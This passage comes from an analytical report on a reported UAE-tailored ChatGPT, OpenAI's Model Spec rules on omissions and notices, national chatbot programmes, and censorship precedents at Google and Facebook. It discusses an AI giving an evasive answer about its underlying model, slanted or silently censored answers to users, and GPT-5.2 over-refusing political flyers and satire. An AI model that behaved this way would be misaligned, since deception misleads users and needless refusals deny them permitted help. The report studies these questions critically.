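|---|---|---|
| Red-line principles | Cover every deployment | Unchanged |
| Levels of authority | Five, from root to guideline | Fundamentally unchanged, but moved into the section on human intent |
| Purpose of root rules | More emphasis on physical harm and on protecting the levels of authority | More emphasis on personal information and applicable law |
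| Objective point of view | The default | Still the default; the model can take a side when asked |
| Limiting the side effects of a model's actions | Root | User |
| Human oversight | No separate section | New section on supporting correction and shutdown |
| Social norms | No separate default | New default to follow relevant norms |
| Style rules, and sections on curiosity and loving humanity | Detailed | Mostly retired |

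The consumer promises were in the same section of the Spec as the red lines, so they presumably survived too. The rule on legal notices is less certain to have survived, because Mowshowitz concentrated on changes that looked new and important and might have passed over a small edit to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports no such edit, but does report that most rules are still defaults that developers can change. G42 therefore probably has about as much freedom as it had in February.

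The greater emphasis on applicable law could make a model more likely to follow Emirati speech restrictions, although the new wording only explains the purpose of root rules and adds no restriction. The default on social norms might matter more in daily use, because a model could take "relevant norms" in Abu Dhabi to include not criticising rulers. At the same time, OpenAI added another default on human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That default supports telling people about criticism of rulers. Since a developer can normally change either default, a government customer could keep whichever it preferred.

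### Six cases

Suppose a resident asks global ChatGPT to summarise the human rights report, and an official asks the same of a ministry's chatbot that G42 has built on OpenAI's API. Either answer might omit the trial with a notice that something was left out, omit it without notice, or present the government's account of it as fact.

| Answer | Global ChatGPT | Government tool supplied through G42 |
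|---|---|---|
| Notified omission | Permitted if the law requires the omission | Permitted |
| Silent omission | Forbidden | Forbidden by the Spec if the reason is legal, though the February statement leaves room for doubt; otherwise sometimes permitted |
| Asserted official line | Forbidden, unless the user asks for that side | Permitted by the objectivity rule; the red lines might forbid it |

In global ChatGPT, OpenAI needs a legal reason to remove information about the trial, and official displeasure doesn't count as one. OpenAI must also give users a notice that identifies the type of information removed and explains why. The message in Albergotti's hypothetical example would tell users that their request violated the law, which gives a reason but doesn't clearly describe what is missing.

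Omitting information from global ChatGPT's answers without telling users would break OpenAI's promise to give notice if the reason were legal. If the reason were political, the omission would break the rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

The main Emirati speech laws don't require praise for the government, so they don't justify using OpenAI's exception for legal compliance to add the government's political line to global ChatGPT. If a future law did require praise, ChatGPT would still have to identify what it had added. Users who want the government's side can ask for it, since the Spec allows the model to argue for almost any position on request.

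By default, the government tool should tell users when it can't help with something. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to use only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. Answering in kilometres without comment would mislead the user, so the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. Likewise, a ministry's chatbot instructed to skip a court case should mention that it can't cover the case.

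That default has an exception for instructions that a developer explicitly marks as confidential. The model may then follow them without saying so, and if the official asks about them, it should neither confirm nor deny that they exist. The Spec ranks revealing confidential information as the worst outcome, below lying. OpenAI calls lying a last resort and expects such situations to be extremely rare. But in another example, a developer wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves a reply in which Fred tells a user who asks that it isn't sure.

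OpenAI's Spec has a different rule for legal omissions, requiring a notice in each response and not limiting this to consumer products. G42 couldn't cancel the requirement, because it is at system level. In the February statement, however, OpenAI lists notices only among its consumer promises, so it could argue that it never meant to promise them to anyone else. The Spec's wording should probably count for more, because OpenAI trains its models to follow it.

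Together, these rules mean the official should get a notice if the ministry's chatbot leaves out the trial because Emirati law requires it, but may get none if the government would simply rather not discuss the trial and G42 has marked the instruction as confidential. OpenAI probably didn't intend to allow more secrecy for a political preference than for a legal requirement.

G42 could also avoid the notice without breaking any rule on how the model behaves. The Spec governs what the model writes, but G42 might afterwards run its own content filter, which could delete both the notice and the sentence about the trial, or it might keep the report out of the documents the chatbot can search. OpenAI would then have to rely on its separate usage policies, which prohibit some forms of intentional deception by developers.

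### Is a government tool a consumer product?

A chatbot for civil servants is almost certainly not a first-party consumer product. The UAE version would probably reach officials through OpenAI's API or an organisation's ChatGPT subscription. In the Spec, OpenAI encourages API developers and the administrators of those subscriptions to follow its consumer promises, but it doesn't require them to. OpenAI's reasons are that the promises may not make sense for every organisation, and that users can always go to its consumer products for a transparent service.

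A chatbot on a ministry's public website is harder to classify. Members of the public use it, but the ministry, not OpenAI, provides it. Calling it ChatGPT wouldn't settle the classification, because organisations' subscriptions also carry that name and OpenAI excludes them.

OpenAI and G42 could make a good case that the consumer promises don't apply even there. Organisations often limit what their chatbots discuss. One of OpenAI's examples is a shop's assistant that steers customers towards the shop's products and doesn't mention competitors. A ministry's chatbot could reasonably explain the ministry's policies without giving equal space to its critics, just as its press office does. Anyone who wanted other views could use global ChatGPT.

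The opposing argument is that OpenAI may be making the change itself. The Spec exempts developers and administrators from the consumer promises, but Albergotti reported that OpenAI was helping to build a fine-tuned model. If OpenAI trained the political line into the weights, it would have changed the default instead of letting its customer override it. The levels of authority don't settle this, because they rank written rules and messages and don't cover training examples. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in its explanation of its approach to the Model Spec that the document also contains public commitments about training intent. This makes it harder to treat the training of a government's model as a matter for the customer alone.

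The wording of the objectivity rule also supports a stricter reading. OpenAI tells the model not to let outsiders introduce biases or omissions "where objectivity is expected", and gives consumer ChatGPT as the leading example without limiting the rule to it. Someone who asks a ministry's website how to recover unpaid wages surely expects an accurate answer. Even if they can use global ChatGPT instead, that helps only if they suspect that something is missing.

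The permissive reading fits the text better for an internal tool, because officials know whose chatbot they are using and OpenAI explicitly lets organisations with such tools depart from the consumer promises. But the stricter reading is more persuasive for a public service, especially if it carries the ChatGPT name and OpenAI did the tuning. OpenAI could settle this by stating whether a government chatbot for residents must meet the consumer promises.

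### How far the red lines reach

The red lines matter most for the government tool because they apply whether or not it is a consumer product. They also take priority over local law. In the Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow applicable law only as far as the red lines allow.

Some requests would clearly cross OpenAI's red lines, such as an official asking the chatbot to search thousands of social media accounts and list everyone who had mocked the president. Mocking the president is a crime in the UAE, but such a search would be hard to distinguish from mass surveillance, and using the list to jail critics would be persecution. Another root rule stops the model from enforcing laws on its own initiative, so it should not report a user who mocks the president. That rule doesn't stop a ministry from reading its own chatbot's logs, though the red lines on privacy and persecution might.

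Manipulation is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't define "scaled manipulation", and its more specific root rule covers only content aimed at particular people or groups. Under that rule, the model may write a persuasive speech for a political candidate, but not posts that play on the economic anxieties of young people in Britain. The rule would therefore allow a chatbot that gave everyone the same argument for monarchy and prohibit one that used a resident's age and nationality to choose the most effective argument.

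A stricter reader could answer that "scaled" must cover something that "targeted" doesn't, or OpenAI wouldn't have used both words. If a ministry's chatbot gave the same slanted account to millions of people who believed it was neutral, that would look like manipulation at scale, even though nobody tailored the message. In its rule against the model having an agenda of its own, OpenAI lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways a model can steer people. A slanted summary uses the same techniques, although the agenda in this case would be the government's.

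The strict reading gets further support from a root-level section, where OpenAI writes that the model should not censor topics in a way that, if repeated at scale, might shut some viewpoints out of public life. A national chatbot that never mentioned criticism of the 2024 trial would fit that description. But the section is mainly about how to interpret unclear requests, and OpenAI adds that the assumptions described there must never override higher-level instructions. G42 could argue that the model should therefore follow a clear instruction to omit the trial.

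Exclusion could also occur in services that are less obviously political. If a labour ministry's chatbot explained how to recover a passport from an employer in its Arabic answers but not in its Urdu ones, it would put many migrant workers at a disadvantage. The red line should cover this if the difference were deliberate. An accidental gap in the Urdu training data would be harder to classify, because OpenAI promises not to let people use its models for exclusion, which seems to imply intent.

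The red line on civic participation may have less effect in the UAE than in a democracy, because Emiratis don't elect their rulers. OpenAI doesn't say which civic processes it means. Public consultations, petitions and complaints to ministries could all count, so a chatbot that discouraged people from complaining to a ministry might cross the line. A chatbot that argued for keeping the monarchy probably wouldn't, unless it also discouraged people from taking part in an existing civic process.

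Safety-critical information is partly protected too. OpenAI promises easy access to it only in consumer products, but under the Spec's rule on local law, the model should still provide it despite a legal restriction where the red lines require it. If a missile hit a street in Abu Dhabi and the authorities had not acknowledged it, a warning to stay away might contradict an official announcement and so break Emirati law. OpenAI's rules favour giving the warning, but they are less clear about whether a government tool has to give it, because that depends on which red line a refusal would break.

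The red lines probably don't forbid a chatbot for officials that openly presents the government's position. They would more plausibly forbid a public service that hid its slant. But OpenAI makes the decision, and the terms are so broad that it could defend ruling either way.

### Who checks compliance?

OpenAI writes the Spec, trains its models to follow it and tests the results. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from early 2025, describes a set of difficult prompts that models and human experts created together to measure how well OpenAI's models kept to each principle. The newer models did significantly better than the company's best system from May 2024, though OpenAI still saw considerable room for improvement. It also published the prompts, so outsiders can run them on any OpenAI model they have access to, but they don't have access to the UAE version.

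Constantin notes that OpenAI still describes even its ordinary models as not yet fully reflecting the Spec. The Oversight Board found that GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks. At least some of those refusals were probably mistakes, because the Spec allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience. A tester who found the same behaviour in the UAE version therefore couldn't assume that OpenAI had agreed to it.

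OpenAI also enforces its usage policies against developers by monitoring automatically for violations and, in some cases, taking action against accounts. If G42 hid a political slant from residents, OpenAI would have to decide whether its partner had deceived them, even though OpenAI has large contracts in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati fund among its shareholders.

The February statement doesn't provide for an outside auditor or a complaints procedure. In it, OpenAI promised to keep sharing what it learns about localization, but it didn't promise to publish the instructions, training examples or test results for any country's version. An independent audit of the UAE version would need all three, and access to any filters G42 added. Whether anyone has commissioned such an audit is not public.

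It is also unclear whether ChatGPT has ever notified a user, in the UAE or elsewhere, that it left something out for legal reasons. OpenAI's February statement included no sample notice, and the Spec's rule on local law has no worked example, although many of its other rules have several.

A lack of notices could mean that global ChatGPT omits nothing for legal reasons in the UAE, or that it omits things without notifying users. Users could start to tell which by repeatedly comparing its answers in Abu Dhabi with those in a country with few speech restrictions. If the Abu Dhabi answers consistently left out the same facts without a notice, that would suggest OpenAI had broken its promise to disclose such omissions.

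## Are other countries getting their own versions of ChatGPT?

At least one other country, Estonia, has a version of ChatGPT that behaves differently from the public one. Secondary-school students there can use an app built on ChatGPT that asks them questions instead of writing their essays. Most other governments that have signed up with OpenAI are getting things such as subscriptions, teacher training or a data centre rather than a custom version.

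### OpenAI for Countries and "democratic AI"

OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, on 7 May as part of its Stargate data-centre project. It offered to help countries build data centres at home, to provide a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, to keep improving the security of its models, and to raise a national start-up fund with local partners. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase.

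The customised ChatGPT would fit each country's language and culture and help with health care, education and public services. OpenAI didn't explain how far the customisation could go. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* called this one of the big questions about the programme, because it could affect whether a country chose American or Chinese AI.

OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were letting people choose how they work with and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and allowing free competition.

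The first partner was the UAE, whose rulers are unelected. The definition covers how people build and use AI, not how a partner country chooses its government, so this is less of a contradiction than it sounds. Under the second example, a chatbot that helps officials draft letters would be fine, but one that presented the monarchy's account of events to residents as neutral would be much harder to defend.

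OpenAI's security principles for the programme suggest a narrower meaning of "democratic". They describe building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and working with the American officials who control exports. In practice, whether a system counts as democratic may depend more on who built it than on what a government does with it. OpenAI also promises to evaluate risks before each deployment of a new model. It refers to its Preparedness Framework, which deals with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the evaluation could easily miss a political slant.

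### Who has signed up

By January 2026, 11 countries had joined the programme, according to a Reuters count in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pushes for Greater Worldwide AI Use in Education and Health*. That month George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the programme, expanded it to include health, disaster response, cyber security and job skills. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) argued that many countries were using only a fraction of what AI could already do.

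At least 14 countries had some kind of partnership by early December:

| Country | What the partnership covers |
|---|---|
| UAE | Data centres, government and business use, education |
| Norway, Germany | Data centres |
| Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago | Mainly education |
| Italy | Universities, through the conference of rectors |
| Ireland | Education, skills or start-ups |
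| Singapore | Education, within a wider partnership |
| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for people who complete a course |
| Chile | Training for civil servants, help for start-ups |

This list is probably incomplete, and its contents depend on what counts as a partnership. It includes Germany and Ireland because OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) mentions work there, though that work may not formally belong to the programme. It excludes Canada because Osborne has only courted the country for data centres, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

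Joining can also commit a country to very little. Chile's agreement, signed on 17 November, is non-binding and requires no spending or purchases. OpenAI and the Chilean science ministry still have to work out what each will provide.

OpenAI has met its target of ten if that meant partnerships of any kind. But the programme has changed. OpenAI first described the projects as infrastructure collaborations, and most of those in the table have more to do with schools than with data centres.

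Malta has a deal for free ChatGPT subscriptions rather than its own version of the model. On 16 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that Maltese citizens could have ChatGPT Plus free for a year after taking a course in using AI, developed by the University of Malta. OpenAI mentioned no change to how the model answers. News sites had wrongly reported that everyone in the UAE would get a similar offer.

### What Estonia changed

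Estonia's agreement with OpenAI is older than OpenAI for Countries. In February 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply the country's secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities, starting with students in grades 10 and 11 by September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI said in its statement on localization that it was piloting a localized ChatGPT in Estonia and exploring pilots with other countries, which it did not name.

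Estonia's student app is part of AI Leap, a national programme funded equally by the state and private companies, with a budget of €4 million for its pilot year. Ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about Greek gods if a student asks for one. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for civil servants, says the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that if a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app might ask for an example of a metal that reacts.

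Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave. For instance, it should help students plan, get them to explain their reasoning, and reassure them that confusion is part of learning. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short.

They also made several changes that have little to do with teaching methods. The chatbot gives short answers, always in Estonian except in language lessons. It can recognise signs that a student is in trouble and suggest Estonian support services. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, AI Leap's chief executive, told Thian that a chatbot telling Estonian teenagers to call 911 was no use because the local number is 112.

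Visak also said that all the data stays in Europe and that Estonian law now treats students' chats as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's consent. Emirati civil servants using the UAE version would probably want the same protection, but nobody has said whether the ministry could read their chats.

AI Leap's own development team refines the app's system instructions after feedback from users, so much of the Estonian version is probably a system prompt on top of an ordinary OpenAI model. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned the model, but the public descriptions of the app don't mention fine-tuning. If OpenAI didn't fine-tune it, the UAE version would involve a deeper change than the Estonian one, since OpenAI's officials described the UAE version as fine-tuned.

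### How the Estonian pilot has gone

The app did not launch in September as planned. ERR News reported in *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that students didn't want to use it and that the law didn't allow it in schools. Estonia amended the law in December 2025, and students got access from late January 2026. Their teachers had been using premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini since August.

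Estimates of the app's reach vary a good deal:

| Date | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 7,700 with activated accounts, just under half of them using it each week | Apolitical |
| May 2026 | About half of 20,000 using it | The education minister, Kristina Kallas |
| May 2026 | "Over 20,000" reached by ChatGPT Edu | OpenAI |

Kallas gave her figure to Politico, and Fintech Baltic relayed it. The figure in OpenAI (2026) almost certainly includes everyone who could have an account. According to the March numbers, fewer than one in five of the 20,000 students used the app in a typical week. AI Leap says it isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, but a government reading OpenAI's figure could easily overestimate how popular the app was.

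The reviews are mixed too. About 900 students tried the app before its release and liked being asked questions. Later ratings were worse. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November, gives the app a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5, which means the share of respondents who would not recommend the app was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share who keenly would. Both scores are based on only 182 responses, so neither is strong evidence. Students may also dislike the app because it won't give them a finished essay, which is why teachers want it.

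Nobody knows yet whether students learn more with it. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and the students' chat logs. Apolitical expected results before the end of 2026, but OpenAI's November report contained none. The teachers' results are about their own use of AI, which 723 of them estimated saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week.

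OpenAI acknowledged in its November report, which it introduced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It also advised governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. This is good advice for the UAE too, although the customer there might want a veto more than the supplier would.

Estonia is expanding AI Leap without having the results. The expansion covers general and vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, the European Union's education information network.

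### Estonia worries about values too

AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it from January to June 2026. AI Leap's summary lists 12 risks. One, which the centre calls "value drift", is that an app controlled by a foreign company may convey values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. The centre also warned that an app not grounded enough in the local curriculum and culture could threaten the Estonian language.

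An Emirati official could use almost the same words to explain why the UAE wants its own ChatGPT. A school curriculum isn't politically neutral. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government disputes, so a history tutor that follows the curriculum will teach the Estonian view.

Estonians can argue with their curriculum in public, and AI Leap published a list of its app's risks on its website. In the UAE, someone who publicly disputed the government's account of an event could be breaking the cybercrime law. It is also much easier to tell what the Estonian app withholds. A student who gets a question instead of an essay knows the essay is missing and can get one from ordinary ChatGPT.

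### Jordan, Singapore and the rest of the education programme

In January, OpenAI (2026) started Education for Countries, a branch of the main programme, with eight partners, including Estonia, Jordan and the UAE. In May it reported on progress in five of them, but the UAE was not among the five.

Jordan has by far the most users. OpenAI said that more than a million students and 100,000 teachers there had "engaged" an education assistant called Siraj. "Engaged" could mean anything from daily use to a single question. OpenAI didn't describe how Siraj's answers differ from ordinary ChatGPT's, but it presumably has at least some instructions about school subjects and pupils' ages.

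Siraj deserves more attention than it has had because Jordan is the partner most like the UAE. Jordan is an Arab monarchy with a government-backed assistant that much of the population can use. Anyone with access could ask Siraj about the king in Arabic and compare its answers with those of ordinary ChatGPT. If Siraj were noticeably more deferential, that would be the first evidence that a national project of this kind had taken on a political slant.

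Singapore joined in May. Its education ministry and GovTech, the government's technology agency, build their own tools with OpenAI's support. One use is to help students learn their mother-tongue languages, which in Singapore's schools are usually Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. The ministry is also trying other companies' tools.

The other partner countries seem not to have customized the model. Kazakhstan has rolled out ChatGPT Edu nationally, and 44,000 teachers sent it 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. Greece focused on rules for schools. Under a ministerial decision of May 2026, which 박정환 describes based on OpenAI's report, a trained teacher must supervise the use of AI, and schools may not let it make grading decisions alone or use it to profile students.

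### The national versions side by side

| | Estonia | Jordan | Singapore | UAE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Upper secondary students | School students and teachers | School students | The government; possibly residents |
| Language | Estonian | Presumably Arabic | Mother-tongue languages | Emirati Arabic |
| Adapted to | Teaching methods, curriculum, local emergency services | Schoolwork; OpenAI gave no details | Language learning | Speech restrictions, according to unnamed sources |
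| Political content | None reported | None reported | None reported | A line consistent with the monarchy's, which one source said the UAE hoped for |
| Hosting | Data stays in Europe | No details from OpenAI | No details from OpenAI | Not announced; OpenAI can run its general models in the UAE |
| Public documentation | Descriptions of the criteria, a risk assessment, a trial in progress | User numbers | A short description | OpenAI's confirmation that it exists |

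The most common feature is support for the local language, and Estonia and the UAE also care where their data goes. In each case, a public body helps decide what the chatbot should do. So it isn't unusual for a government to ask OpenAI for a chatbot that works in its language and can answer questions about its institutions.

The UAE version is unusual in three ways. It is for the government, while the others are for schools. Its reported restrictions come from laws on political speech. The public learned of it from a news story, whereas OpenAI announced the others itself, usually quoting an official who welcomed the project. The political restrictions are the most serious difference, but the claim about them relies on one unnamed person. The secrecy is better established, and it makes that claim harder to check.

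### Google in Estonia

Estonia worked with both OpenAI and Google on specialised chatbots for students, according to Shah (2026) in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. AI Leap has also worked with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the language and cultural accuracy of both companies' models.

Little is public about what Google changed, so it's hard to tell whether it goes further than OpenAI in adapting a model. Having two suppliers still helps Estonia, which can give both the same requirements, compare the results, and turn to the other if one raises its price or refuses a change. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so neither company has much commercial reason to improve its model's Estonian unless someone pushes for it.

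The UAE could do the same, and it has more to bargain with, including its own models and a stake in OpenAI. Competition could also work against OpenAI's rules, because G42 could build a political line into an open model, such as one of Mistral's, without asking OpenAI. That may give OpenAI a reason to be flexible, but it also means that OpenAI's refusal alone might not prevent such a chatbot.

### Does OpenAI need regional versions to expand?

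Albergotti suggested that OpenAI might need regional versions of ChatGPT to expand around the world. The evidence so far is against this for the public version of ChatGPT. By May 2026, more than 900 million people were using it each week, and the only localized version OpenAI had named was for teenagers in one small country. People in Malta and Kazakhstan were getting the same products as everybody else.

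The simplest alternative is to give everyone the same model and tell users when it omits something for legal reasons, as OpenAI has promised to do for its consumer products. This costs far less than maintaining dozens of models. But some governments may object to the notices, since telling users that the law forbids an answer also draws attention to the law. A government that doesn't want its citizens to think about a subject at all would prefer omissions without notice, which OpenAI's rules for global ChatGPT don't allow.

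A government also needs some kind of local version, rather than a notice, if it wants ChatGPT to be a patient Estonian tutor. This version can be simple, with a system prompt, a set of tests and a list of helplines. Most countries that want their own ChatGPT would probably be satisfied with this. It's cheap enough to repeat for every partner, and when OpenAI releases a better model, the country can reuse its instructions and rerun the tests.

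Governments could instead build on open models. The Tartu ethicists also considered this risky, because an app that relied on Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. They listed risks of staying with the foreign service too, such as higher prices and outages. Estonia has so far accepted those risks. The UAE is one of the few small countries that could realistically build on open models, because it has K2 and the chips to run it.

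Albergotti's suggestion makes more sense for contracts with governments. A ministry can insist on a dialect, a data centre or a list of forbidden subjects before it signs, and OpenAI wants the business. Fine-tuned versions are therefore most likely where the state is the customer and has money or something else that OpenAI needs. The UAE has both. Chile's memorandum includes no money.

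## Should an AI company adapt a chatbot to a government's political line?

An AI company can reasonably let a government decide how a chatbot for government staff words a letter or which official names it uses. The company has a much weaker case for training a chatbot to present the government's view of a political trial as settled fact, especially to residents. The main Emirati speech laws don't require that, and people in the UAE could presumably still use global ChatGPT if OpenAI refused.

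Hardly anyone has publicly debated the UAE version. The best-developed arguments come from older disputes over Google in China and Facebook in Vietnam, where American companies had to decide how much censorship to accept in exchange for access to users.

### Google in China

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. The next month, Google told a House committee that the service would expand access to information overall, and that users would see a clear notice whenever it removed links. Committee members called the company a "functionary of the Chinese government". In January 2010, Google (2010) said it would no longer censor its results, citing cyberattacks, the surveillance they had revealed and new limits on online speech. It withdrew the search engine that March.

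Seven years later Google began building another one, called Dragonfly. The Intercept, an American news site, revealed the project in August 2018 from internal documents. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Dragonfly would remove banned websites from its results and tell users that some results might be missing because of "statutory requirements". For some searches it would show no results. The blacklist also covered spelling corrections and suggested searches, so the app would not lead users to banned subjects.

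In October 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the idea of a censored search service for China. He said Google could answer "well over 99%" of Chinese queries and give people better information about cancer treatment than they had (Meyer, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Finally Opens Up About That Censored Search Service*).

By December the project had stalled. Engineers had used search data from a Chinese web directory that Google owned to work out which sites to block, without telling the company's privacy team. The team found out from the press and objected, and the engineers lost access to the data, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated Dragonfly, according to *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During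 Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

Leaks, staff opposition and bad publicity did more to stop Dragonfly than any written rule. Google's withdrawal left Chinese users with Baidu, the censored local search engine.

### Facebook in Vietnam

Vietnam had more leverage because Facebook was already popular there and earned nearly $1 billion a year from the country. Vietnam's cybersecurity law gives companies 24 hours to take down content that offends the authorities, according to Human Rights Watch (2020).

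In February 2020, state-owned telecoms companies in Vietnam took Facebook's local servers offline, and the site was unusable at times for about seven weeks. The servers came back after Facebook agreed to restrict far more "anti-state" posts, according to Voice of America's *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*. Facebook geo-blocked the posts, hiding them from users in Vietnam but leaving them visible elsewhere.

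In August the government asked for more. A Facebook official said in BusinessLIVE's *Vietnam threatens to shut down Facebook over political content* (2020) that the company had refused, even though Vietnam had threatened to shut it down. But late that year Mark Zuckerberg personally decided to comply, according to three people cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The case against Mark Zuckerberg* (2021). He argued that going offline would do even more harm to free speech in Vietnam.

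| Period | Items restricted in Vietnam | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 | 77 | Amnesty International's *Viet Nam* (2020) |
| January–June 2020 | 834 | Amnesty International |
| July–December 2020 | More than 2,200 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| January–June 2024 | More than 3,200 | Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024) |
| Apparently July–December 2025 | More than 5,300 | Meta's *Vietnam* |

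The numbers dipped in 2021, and some totals include comments as well as posts, so they are only a rough guide to how much criticism disappeared. The rules also changed. Two former employees told The Washington Post that Meta, Facebook's owner, kept an internal list of Communist Party officials whom users should not criticise, and that the Vietnamese authorities had largely shaped it. In the article, which Sun Journal reprinted in 2023, a consultant says Vietnamese officials had concluded that "these firms will bend".

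The latest demands go beyond removing posts. In August 2026, according to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*, Vietnam told the company to change the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, so that fewer people would see posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta took the subject off the list of trending topics in Vietnam but left it in people's feeds and in search. The same month, Vietnam demanded that Meta block 100 Facebook pages and profiles, mostly those of critics abroad, and Meta temporarily blocked 23 of them.

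Meta complied more fully in Saudi Arabia, the closer comparison for the UAE. The Saudi authorities reported 183 accounts and pages that month, including news and satire. Meta removed 92 of them under its own rules and blocked the other 91 inside the country.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Google and Facebook hid things other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself, so it can replace an explanation as well as withhold one. A Vietnamese reader can find a geo-blocked post by travelling to Thailand, but an Emirati official who reads a slanted summary has no uncensored original to look for.

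Outsiders can also check whether the number of posts Meta blocks in Vietnam is rising, whereas slanted answers are much harder to count.

The bargaining positions also differ. China and Vietnam could block a service for the whole public, whereas the Emirati government is a customer, and no report mentions a threat to block ChatGPT. If OpenAI refused the political part of the job, it might lose a contract or a favour from an investor, but ordinary users would be unaffected unless the government retaliated.

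The comparison helps OpenAI in one respect. The Oversight Board, which found several models reluctant to criticise restrictive governments, describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to obey a bad law, since people elsewhere can still see the content. A separate model for the UAE would similarly keep Emirati limits in the UAE, which would be better than putting them into the model everyone uses.

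### The case for adapting the chatbot

The easiest argument to accept is that an employer may decide how its own tools speak, as OpenAI's rules already allow.

But officials also use chatbots to find things out, and what they learn affects other people. Suppose an official deciding whether to renew a foreign journalist's residence permit asks a chatbot to summarize her work. A chatbot trained to treat criticism as an attack on the state might describe careful reporting as hostile. The journalist would never see the summary or any notice on the official's screen, so she couldn't correct the description. A government's freedom to set the voice of a speechwriting tool therefore doesn't extend to a tool that supplies facts for decisions about the public.

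Pichai and Zuckerberg argued instead that people are better off with a limited service than with none. In December 2005, Microsoft deleted a popular blog by Zhao Jing, a Chinese journalist who wrote as Michael Anti. Zhao still thought Chinese people were probably better off with Microsoft and Google in the country, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*. The dissident Liu Xiaobo rejected the same reasoning when Yahoo used it.

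Zhao's view deserves weight because it came from someone harmed by the compromise, but it doesn't fit the UAE well. ChatGPT is already available there, and a government chatbot could draft letters and explain visa rules in Emirati Arabic without taking the monarchy's side. Pichai's 99 per cent figure supports this. If so few questions are political, a chatbot that answers them honestly, or openly declines to, is still useful for nearly everything else.

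Open notices are better than silent blocking, and both Google and Microsoft made them part of their defence in 2006. But some notices are more useful than others. Yahoo put a small-print notice at the bottom of every Chinese results page, whatever the user had searched for. Human Rights Watch argued that real transparency would mean telling users how many results were missing, why, and who had made the decision. Platforms may also fail to give any notice. Truong Chau Huu Danh, a Vietnamese journalist with 150,000 followers, told Amnesty International that hundreds of his posts on subjects such as a rice-export ban had vanished in 2020 without notice from Facebook.

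A slant is harder to disclose than an omission. A government that wants residents to take its view as neutral is unlikely to accept a label on each slanted answer saying that it favours the government. It might accept a general label on the whole chatbot, but users couldn't tell which answers the label applied to, the same problem as with Yahoo's small print.

The last argument in favour is that if the company refuses, somebody worse will take the work. Yahoo's experience in China gives this some support. Yahoo gave the police data that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao. In 2005 it handed its Chinese business to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Jack Ma, said Alibaba would have given the police the data too.

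However, foreign suppliers aren't always more liberal than local ones. In 2006 Human Rights Watch found that Yahoo censored its Chinese search results more heavily than its competitors did. Governments also can't always replace a foreign supplier. Vietnam promoted its own social networks, but none became popular. If the UAE went to OpenAI because ChatGPT was better than the local models, OpenAI has some power to set terms. G42 could still build a partisan chatbot on an open model, but it would lack ChatGPT's abilities and name.

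### The case against

The Decoder warned in its report on the UAE deal that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because generated text now reaches every part of society. It gave no evidence of such effects, and governments have always been able to make their case through newspapers and schoolbooks. The danger with a chatbot is that it answers the reader's exact question in a helpful tone, and the reader may not know that a government influenced the answer. This danger is greatest in a public service and fairly small in a tool that openly belongs to a press office.

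Vietnam is the best evidence that one concession leads to another. Facebook gave in to the government's demands in April 2020, and the government asked for more in August. The Google employee who leaked the Dragonfly documents feared that China's arrangement would become "a template for many other nations". OpenAI has more reason to worry about this than Google had, because it is selling to many governments at once. If it trains a chatbot to follow Abu Dhabi's political line, the next government customer will ask for the same treatment.

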